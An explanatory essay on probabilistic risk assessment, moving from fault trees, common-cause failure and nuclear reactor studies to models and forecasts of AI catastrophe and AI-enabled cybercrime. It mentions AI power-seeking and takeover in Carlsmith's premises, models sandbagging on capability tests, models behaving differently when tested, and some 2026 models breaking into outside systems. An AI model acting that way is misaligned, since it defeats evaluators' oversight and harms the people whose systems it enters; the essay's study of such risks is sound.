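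Suppose the delivery company fills its depot's tank 100 times a year, and petrol will overflow each time unless something stops the pump. The operator should stop it when the gauge shows the tank is full. If he doesn't, a separate switch should cut the pump off. An overflow requires both safeguards to fail, so they meet at an AND gate. The operator will fail if the gauge sticks or if he isn't watching, so these two causes meet at an OR gate. If the gauge sticks in 0.6% of fillings and his attention lapses in 0.4%, the chance that either happens is 1 − (0.994 × 0.996), or about 1%. The switch also fails 1% of the time. The chance that both safeguards fail is therefore 0.01 × 0.01, or one overflow in 10,000 fillings.

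An **event tree** runs forward from a first failure to its possible consequences. After an overflow, the staff may notice in time to prevent a large cloud of vapour. If they don't, the cloud may or may not ignite. The tree splits at each of these points, and analysts multiply the probabilities along each branch to get the probability of each outcome. At 100 fillings a year, the depot should have one overflow a century. If the staff miss one overflow in ten, and one cloud in ten ignites, the yearly chance of an explosion is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

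The depot's true chance of an explosion is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times higher. The mistake is at the AND gate.

### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if one safeguard's failure doesn't make the other more likely to fail. Suppose one contractor maintains both the gauge and the switch, and a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from maintenance mistakes that disable both at once. The probability that such a mistake disables both is then 0.001 per filling. Each safeguard also fails independently with a probability of 0.009, and the probability that both do so during the same filling is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total probability that both fail is 0.001081, or about 1 in 900. With that figure in the event tree, the yearly chance of an explosion is also about 1 in 900.

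This is a **common-cause failure**, in which one cause disables several safeguards. Adding safeguards helps little if the same cause can disable them too. If the company added a second switch maintained by the same contractor, the chance of an overflow would fall only from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000. An analyst who assumed the safeguards fail independently would calculate 1 in a million. Hiring a different contractor for the first switch would reduce the risk much more than adding the second.

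In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. The systems had separate pumps, but many of their cables ran through the same space. The operators improvised another way of getting water to the reactor, and the core did not melt.

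### The Reactor Safety Study

By the time of the fire, a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, had nearly finished estimating the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the team's work as the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

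Rasmussen's team used two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, to represent about 100 reactors. The event trees started with failures such as a burst pipe and branched according to whether each safety system worked. The team used fault trees to calculate the probability that each system would fail, based on records of pumps, valves and electrical parts and on estimates of human error. They then modelled how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people would die.

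The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It calculated that most such accidents would kill few if any people outside the plant. Its executive summary put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at about one in a million per year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would do so.

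The team's most useful finding was that small leaks, and ordinary disturbances followed by further failures, contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. Regulators had concentrated on such ruptures.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and thought Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in them. It criticised the thin data, some of the statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures. When the team did not know how closely some failures were linked, for example, it calculated one probability for fully independent failures and another for failures that always happened together, and took the geometric mean. For the depot's two safeguards, those probabilities would be 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, giving a geometric mean of 1 in 1,000.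 This is close to the right answer only because the contractor happens to cause a tenth of the failures. If he caused a hundredth of them, the right answer would be about 1 in 5,000.

The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979 and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. In March, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They also thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

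The accident supports the study's ranking of dangers, since it was a small leak that human error made worse. It is harder to reconcile with the study's core-melt rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years, so at that rate the chance of a core melt by then was no more than about 1 in 40.

### How many reactors have melted

Power reactors worldwide have run for just over 20,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, about one core should have melted. Five have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The same tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so it is fairer to count three accidents in total. If such accidents are independent and one is expected, the chance of three or more is about 8%. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the estimate was too low, perhaps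 by a factor of three. Counts that include partial melting and experimental reactors are higher.

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment reply that most of this experience comes from plants that Rasmussen's team did not study. Chernobyl was a Soviet design whose power could surge when its cooling water boiled, and it had no Western-style containment building. The team gave little attention to floods. Later assessments cover floods, fires and earthquakes more thoroughly, use data from the particular plant, and model failures with a common cause more carefully. After Three Mile Island, American operators changed their training and control rooms, and no American power reactor has had a meltdown since.

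The reply is a good reason not to judge a new reactor by Chernobyl, but it also leaves little experience to support the estimates for new reactors. Westinghouse calculates a core-damage rate of about 1 in 2 million a year for its AP1000. If that figure is right, we should expect 400 such reactors to have one accident in 5,000 years. Long before then, the main question would be whether the calculation had left something out.

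### Accident precursor analysis

Events that could have led to a meltdown are far more common than meltdowns. Lewis's group recommended studying these events, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to do so in 1979. In **accident precursor analysis**, engineers take a real event and set the probability of each failure that occurred to 1. They give the remaining safeguards their usual chances of failing, then use an event tree to calculate how likely the event was to lead to an accident.

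At the depot, an inspector might find that the switch has not worked for the last 50 fillings. Only the operator was preventing an overflow, so each filling had a 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, chance of ending in an explosion. Over 50 fillings this comes to about 1 in 200, nearly as much risk as the depot normally runs in five years. Because there was no explosion, the company might have recorded only a cheap repair if it had not done the analysis.

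The nuclear commission counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage, given what had already failed, was at least 1 in a million. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the cooling water, much as operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes.

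Analysts can also add up these probabilities and divide by the years of operation to get an accident rate. In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka did this with 169 American precursors from 1969 to 1979. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times Rasmussen's rate. The nuclear industry's safety institute considered this far too high. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, in which even the lower rate would have produced about seven such accidents. Modifications after Three Mile Island may explain part of the difference, but the estimate was probably too high even for the 1970s. Precursors seem more useful for identifying weak safeguards than for estimating an overall accident rate.

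### Carlsmith's six steps to an AI catastrophe

Analysts of advanced AI have no equivalent of the records on pumps and valves. They can still divide a catastrophe into steps and judge each one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did so in an early and influential estimate of the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

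1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that confer power, makes and carries out plans, and understands its own position in the world (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still seem attractive to use (40%).
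4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he used low or high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. These figures don't cover the total risk of catastrophe from AI, because he left out other routes, such as people using AI to seize power.

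One objection, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the multiple-stage fallacy, is that dividing an event into many steps biases the estimate downward. People seldom give a step a probability above 90%, even when they should. Someone who gives six steps 80% each gets 26%, while 95% each would give 74%. People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage and people had failed to stop it, for instance, the later steps would look more likely than they do today. Finally, a single chain of steps omits other ways the event could happen if one step fails.

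Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if they are properly conditional, and people also often make the opposite mistake. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters judged a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, and estimating the steps separately helps to correct this. Carlsmith tested his answer by rewriting his six-premise argument with three differently phrased premises, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this removed much of the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference.

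Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises disagreed widely, with totals ranging from less than one in a million to more than three in four. Dividing the argument into premises helps readers find where they disagree, but the author chooses the premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a closely related argument into different claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

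Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also follow a catastrophe step by step but decline to give a probability. They argue that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path, and that multiplying the same factors in every case would hide important differences. For example, a person can do severe harm with an AI system that has little autonomy, so a formula that always multiplies by autonomy would understate that risk. They also point out that the same institutions may be needed both to prevent a disaster and to recover from one. In fault-tree terms, the collapse of those institutions would be a common-cause failure.

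### Scenario models of AI-enabled cybercrime

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, have tested a method with smaller steps on cybercrime, for which there is more data than for human extinction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected yearly damage from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

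AI could affect the number of groups making attempts, the number of attempts each group makes, the share of attempts that succeed, and the damage each success causes. If 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI then increases the number of groups and the damage per success by a fifth, and the attempts per group and the success rate by half, the expected damage more than triples to $32.4 million a year, even though none of the four quantities has doubled.

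Murray and colleagues reach such estimates in six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method of attack. The team's own categories allowed 560 combinations, so they kept a few that seemed plausible and important.
2. **Build the models.** They divide each attack into stages that an expert can judge, and join these with AND and OR gates. A third kind of gate covers cases in which an attacker can try only one of several options.
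3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** They rely on historical records and ask an expert to check the results. To test this check, the team gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately false, and he objected to all three.
4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** These are mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models.
5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts consider a model that can solve a certain benchmark task and all easier ones, and judge how likely an attacker using it would be to complete each stage. They do this for about five levels of difficulty.
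6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer picks a value for each quantity from an expert's range, calculates the damage, and repeats the process many times. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, and it produces a range of possible yearly losses.

Small steps are easier to judge and show where a defence would help most. But a more detailed model leaves out more of the ways an attack could happen, and experts may imagine different attacks when they judge its parts. One scenario can also take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

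*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Its indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. The paper compares a world without useful AI with one in which attackers have full use of the best models of October 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. It also considers a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task.

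With the models of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The hypothetical model generally raised it further. AI didn't consistently favour weak or strong attackers, and none of the four quantities explained most of the increase across all the scenarios.

Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the estimators judged that existing AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The method also contributed, because the estimators gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which had allowed for rare but very large values. Leaving out those values lowered the average even where nobody had a good reason to think that AI made attacks less harmful.

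The estimators in both cases were AI models. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, but only nine accepted, enough for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. When the team also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, their estimates of the probabilities of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences grow when the quantities are multiplied together. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

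The results therefore give some support to the view that AI increases the damage from several common kinds of cybercrime, but very little support to any particular estimate of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human estimates may also be wrong, because nobody has data linking benchmark scores to the damage criminals do. The team left defenders' responses out of the models, which could make the estimates too high. They also assumed that attacks by any unlisted route never succeed, which could make the estimates too low, and they acknowledge that the method probably understates rare, very large losses.

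All nine estimates would be too low if testers failed to bring out a model's full abilities, either because they didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues describe this failure as a massive common cause of underestimation and expect that it would matter more than any other parameter in a risk model that included it. Anthropic has warned that its models may behave differently in tests, which makes this a practical concern.

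### Bayesian networks

A **Bayesian network** is a diagram in which arrows show which events or conditions affect the probability of others. It can directly represent a common cause, such as an attacker's skill, that affects several steps. Suppose a tenth of attackers are skilled and an attack has two stages. A skilled attacker has a 90% chance of completing each stage, and an unskilled one has a 10% chance. Across all attackers, each stage succeeds 18% of the time, so an analyst who assumed independence would multiply 0.18 by 0.18 and conclude that 3.2% of attacks succeed. The correct figure is (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 9%, because half of the attackers who complete the first stage are skilled and therefore likely to complete the second.

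Analysts can also update the network with new evidence. If a company sees that an attacker has completed the first stage, the probability that he is skilled rises from 10% to 50%, which raises the probability that he will complete the second stage from 18% to 50%.

Murray and colleagues use a fairly simple network to join the stages of each attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader one. It estimates the probability that a whole category of threat has crossed a stated limit, meaning that it has become serious enough to require action, such as an audit or a pause in releasing a model. Some of the inputs come from tests of AI models. The network also includes defences, so it can show how better protection offsets greater ability.

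The case study is phishing. AI can make fraudulent messages more convincing, tailor them to their targets, and automate the work so that criminals can send more. It can also help defenders detect these messages. The network can connect these effects to one another, while a score on a hacking benchmark covers little of this.

Jackson and colleagues describe the proposal's limits in their September 2026 review of the field. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the network can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The number of probabilities needed can also grow quickly. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 8 combinations, while one with ten causes needs 1,024. For threats with little historical data, experts would have to supply most of these numbers.

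Neither approach is much use without a sound account of how the harm would happen. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about cybersecurity, where scarce data and rapid change already make risks hard to quantify. A widely used scoring system rates how severe a software flaw is but largely leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it.

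### Problems that the AI models have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 review by Jackson and colleagues, followed a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It reports broad doubts about the data. A benchmark can show that a model has an ability, but not how often people will use it to do harm or how much harm they will do. Incident reports are closer to real harm, but they often omit whether AI played a part. Attacks carried out without AI are also becoming difficult to find, so analysts are losing the baseline they need to measure AI's effect.

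Most models also assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Measuring these correlations takes a lot of work, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Each estimated correlation is also uncertain, so including them can make a model more realistic but less reliable. Many participants doubted that existing data justify very detailed models.

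The selected scenarios cover only part of the danger, so many current estimates are probably lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough to show that a risk is too high, but it can't show that a system is safe, which is usually what a developer wants to establish before releasing a model.

Validation is the hardest problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but nobody can do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened. Analysts can vary the inputs to see whether the answer changes much, although a stable answer may still be wrong. They can also test parts of a model. For example, researchers could run a controlled trial in which only some novices get an AI system, then compare the difference in success between the two groups with the model's estimate.

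Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions instead of looking for the best one. Two models might disagree about the yearly damage but agree on which of three defences would reduce it most. The Reactor Safety Study is an encouraging precedent, because its ranking of accidents proved more useful than its estimate of the core-melt rate. But agreement is weaker evidence if the models could share a mistake, for example because they rely on the same benchmark or use the same AI system to simulate the experts.

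Precursor analysis might give AI developers some of the evidence they lack. For each of the 2026 break-ins by AI systems, analysts could ask which safeguards had failed, which were still working, and how likely those were to fail too. They would need detailed records from the developers, but Jackson and colleagues find that near misses involving AI are not well documented. They would also need failure rates for safeguards that developers have used for only a few years and keep changing.

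## Estimating probability from past records and expert judgement

Fault trees and attack models need numbers as inputs, which analysts get from past records or people's judgement. The records usually contain no examples of the catastrophe being assessed. That absence still narrows the range of plausible probabilities a little, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, and one year's outcome has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long quiet spell would be surprising. Statisticians often look for the value of *p* that would produce such a quiet record only 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper bound:

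1. Set the chance of the quiet record at 5%, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the **rule of three**. After a century without an event, the yearly chance could still be about 3%. The delivery company's fuel depot has gone 20 years without an explosion, so the upper bound on its yearly chance of one is about 15%. The company would need 3,000 years without an explosion to show that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000.

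The figure of 3% a year is the highest probability consistent with the record, and anyone who reports it as the finding has mistaken an upper bound for an estimate. A century without an event is also what people should expect if the yearly chance is one in a million.

A company can lengthen its record by pooling it with those of other companies. If 150 similar depots have each run for 20 years without an explosion, their combined record is 3,000 depot-years without one. The depots must be alike and their conditions must stay the same, so a depot that has since doubled its deliveries can't rely on its old record.

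This assumption fits advanced AI poorly. The public has had modern chatbots only since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about four years ago. With so few years of data, the exact formula works better than the shortcut, and it gives an upper bound of 53% a year, which rules out very little. Even that bound assumes that the models of 2022 were as dangerous as those of 2026, some of which have broken into outside computer systems on their own. If the early models were less dangerous, the years they were in use are weak evidence about the risk today.

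Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. If people have had a trillion conversations with AI systems and none has led to a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3 in a trillion per conversation. But if they have another trillion next year, that bound still allows for three catastrophes. For human extinction, the record would show no cases however high the risk, because nobody would survive to record one.

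### How insurers extend a short record

Property insurers had a similar problem with hurricanes. Many of them projected future losses from their own recent claims, which came from a fairly quiet period in Florida and took little account of all the houses that people had since built there. In August 1992 Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15.5 billion, and several went bankrupt. The survivors turned to **catastrophe models**, which have four parts:

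1. **Simulated events.** Modellers study the paths, frequency and strength of recorded storms, and use them to generate perhaps 10,000 years of artificial weather. Some of these storms are stronger than any on record, or hit places that real ones have missed.
2. **Exposure.** The insurer lists the buildings it covers, with their location, value and construction.
3. **Damage.** For each storm the model calculates the wind at each building and the share of its value that such a wind would destroy. Engineers base these shares on tests and past claims.
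4. **Loss curve.** The model applies the terms of the policies, adds up the losses for each simulated year, and ranks the years from worst to best. The resulting curve gives the yearly chance of losing more than any given sum.

An insurer might cover 10,000 houses worth $300,000 each. In one simulated storm, 2,000 of them lose a tenth of their value on average, or $60 million altogether. If each owner bears the first $5,000, the insurer pays $50 million. If the 50th-worst of the 10,000 simulated years costs the insurer $400 million, it loses at least that much in 50 years out of 10,000, so $400 million is its 1-in-200-year loss.

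Simulating ten thousand years of storms adds no evidence about storms beyond the historical record, which in the United States goes back to 1851. Simulations are useful because they combine that record with physics and data on today's buildings. For instance, a hurricane that struck Miami in 1926 would do well over $100 billion of damage now. But a model can include only the kinds of damage its builders thought of. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, modelling firms' first estimates of insured losses fell far short of the eventual figure of about $41 billion, partly because their models had not allowed for levee failures around New Orleans.

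Murray and colleagues' simulations of AI-enabled cybercrime have a similar structure to a hurricane model, but they use guesses by experts, or by AI models standing in for experts, instead of weather records. Modellers of a larger AI catastrophe would have no past events to vary and no established theory of how the damage spreads.

### Capital for a 1-in-200-year loss

The European Union's Solvency II rules, which took effect in 2016, base a legal capital requirement on this kind of curve. An insurer must hold enough capital to cover its losses, from investments as well as claims, in all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes over the coming year. It calculates the amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own model. An insurer exposed only to the simulated storms would need roughly $400 million.

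An insurer that holds exactly the minimum capital has a one-in-200 chance of using it all up in any given year. Over 40 years, the chance of this happening at least once is 18%. The one-in-200 figure is also very hard to check, because even if the model is right, 30 years of good records have an 86% chance of containing no loss that large.

The requirement also doesn't account for how large losses are in the worst 0.5% of years. Two insurers with the same $400 million loss at the 1-in-200 level would need the same capital, even if a slightly worse year would cost one of them $500 million and the other $5 billion. Swiss regulators instead use the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which would be higher for the second insurer. The difference between the two measures matters most for fat-tailed risks, where a few extreme events cause most of the total losses.

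Solvency II is meant to protect an insurer's customers if the insurer fails, so a chemical company or an AI developer that applied the standard to itself would learn little about the harm it might do to other people.

### Expert elicitation

When there are too few records to estimate a probability, organisations ask experts. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior or most confident person can easily decide the group's answer. **Expert elicitation** uses a fixed procedure for collecting and combining estimates to prevent this.

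In the **Delphi method**, experts answer separately and anonymously. An organiser then shows them all the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their own. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method in the 1950s. In the first trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the end, though nobody ever found out whether the true number was in that final range.

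Delphi groups do fairly well on questions whose answers researchers can check. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that these groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 of 16 comparisons. Some of the benefit comes from clearing up misunderstandings about the question. But people may also move their answers toward the middle of the group's range because it is more comfortable, so agreement after three rounds is weaker evidence than agreement at the start.

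Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives experts different weights. Besides the real questions, each expert answers ten or more test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, experts give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being above the true answer, a middle value, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being below it. Over 20 questions, about two true answers should fall outside an expert's ranges, so an expert with eight outside is overconfident.

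Cooke scores each expert on this accuracy and on how narrow their ranges are, since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts who fall below a minimum accuracy get no weight. Scientists have used the method to assess volcanoes and melting ice sheets, among other things.

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this weighting method on 33 studies. They set the experts' weights using some of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Compared with treating all experts equally, weighting produced much narrower ranges, but those ranges contained the true answers somewhat less often. On a score that combined both qualities, weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. This is decent evidence for the method, though Cooke invented it. The test can't show that skill at the test questions carries over to judging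 the risk of a catastrophe. For AI, an analyst could ask experts to predict unpublished test results, but an expert who predicts benchmark scores well may have no special insight into whether an AI system would try to seize power.

### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The best-known estimates of AI catastrophe give every respondent equal weight. In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants and lasted from June to October, according to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute. About half the participants were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants debated in four stages and could earn money for persuading each other.

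In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert put the chance at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

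These results are now dated, since the tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared. FRI has since set up a standing panel that answers new questions every few weeks or months, so researchers can follow the same people's views over time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in an early report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

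The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances. The experts expected a 1% chance by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if AI can match the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

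In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began asking AI models as well. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the median answer of four leading models as 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. FRI points out that in July an AI model matched superforecasters on its standard test of forecasting. The test can only score forecasts whose outcomes are already known, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the forecasts for 2050 are. All four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and have probably learned from much of the same text, including people's published estimates of this risk.

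*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to study a wider range of harm. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 risks, each expert assessed only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

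The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 AI risks, assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%, and five risks remained above 10%.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but if a single cause produced all of them, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated, so their results do not show that at least one catastrophe is very likely.

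The research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger number of AI researchers, including 2,778 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the results of the latest round, held in December 2024. Researchers gave a median probability of 10% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline, up from 5% the year before. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

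In the same survey, the wording of the question shifted the forecast by more than 50 years. The researchers' answers implied a 50% chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers on the extinction question. Its 10% figure matches the researchers' latest median, but it is poor independent evidence that they are right, for the same reason as with FRI's models.

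### Why the estimates differ so much

The main estimates answer different questions:

| Who answered | What counts | By when | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | AI as Normal Technology |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | AI as Normal Technology |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
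| Expert panel, 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI-caused deaths of at least 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.47% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
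| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 10% | Portfolio |

The Delphi study's 21.5% for 2030 is about 70 times the expert panel's 0.3% for the same year, probably in large part because they define catastrophe differently. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but did about $125 billion of damage, and an AI accident that cost as much could count as catastrophic in the Delphi study. The panel's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. For 2050, the panel's median estimate was about 30 times as high for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage (62%) as for the larger disaster (2%).

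The Delphi experts also had to imagine a world with no new safeguards, whereas the panel forecast what would actually happen. Allowing for pragmatic safeguards lowers the Delphi estimate from 21.5% to 12%, so this difference explains less than a factor of two of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

The choice of average can also change the estimate. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report means, while FRI reports medians. In the 2024 survey of researchers, the mean was 18.3%, almost twice the median.

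Estimates depend on which experts are asked, but specialists do not always give higher ones than superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting, that those who volunteered may be especially worried, and that people may be more concerned about the risks they specialise in. On the 2026 panel, however, superforecasters gave the smaller AI disaster a 70% chance, slightly more than the experts did.

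The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they are given. An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might put 20 on each, which is close to the highest Delphi result of 21.5%. But the experts rated some risks well below others, so they weren't simply splitting the points evenly.

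Nobody has yet put both questions to the same people in the same format, so the exact contribution of each difference is unknown. The two results are compatible, though, because someone could reasonably think that AI has a one in five chance of causing $100 billion of damage by 2030 and a one in 300 chance of killing a tenth of humanity.

Question format has also caused problems in FRI's own work. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises FRI for asking what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, but reporting the answers as the probability of each. An expert who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has almost no chance of happening. This makes it harder to judge how much weight the rapid-progress forecasts deserve, though it doesn't directly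 affect the catastrophe estimates.

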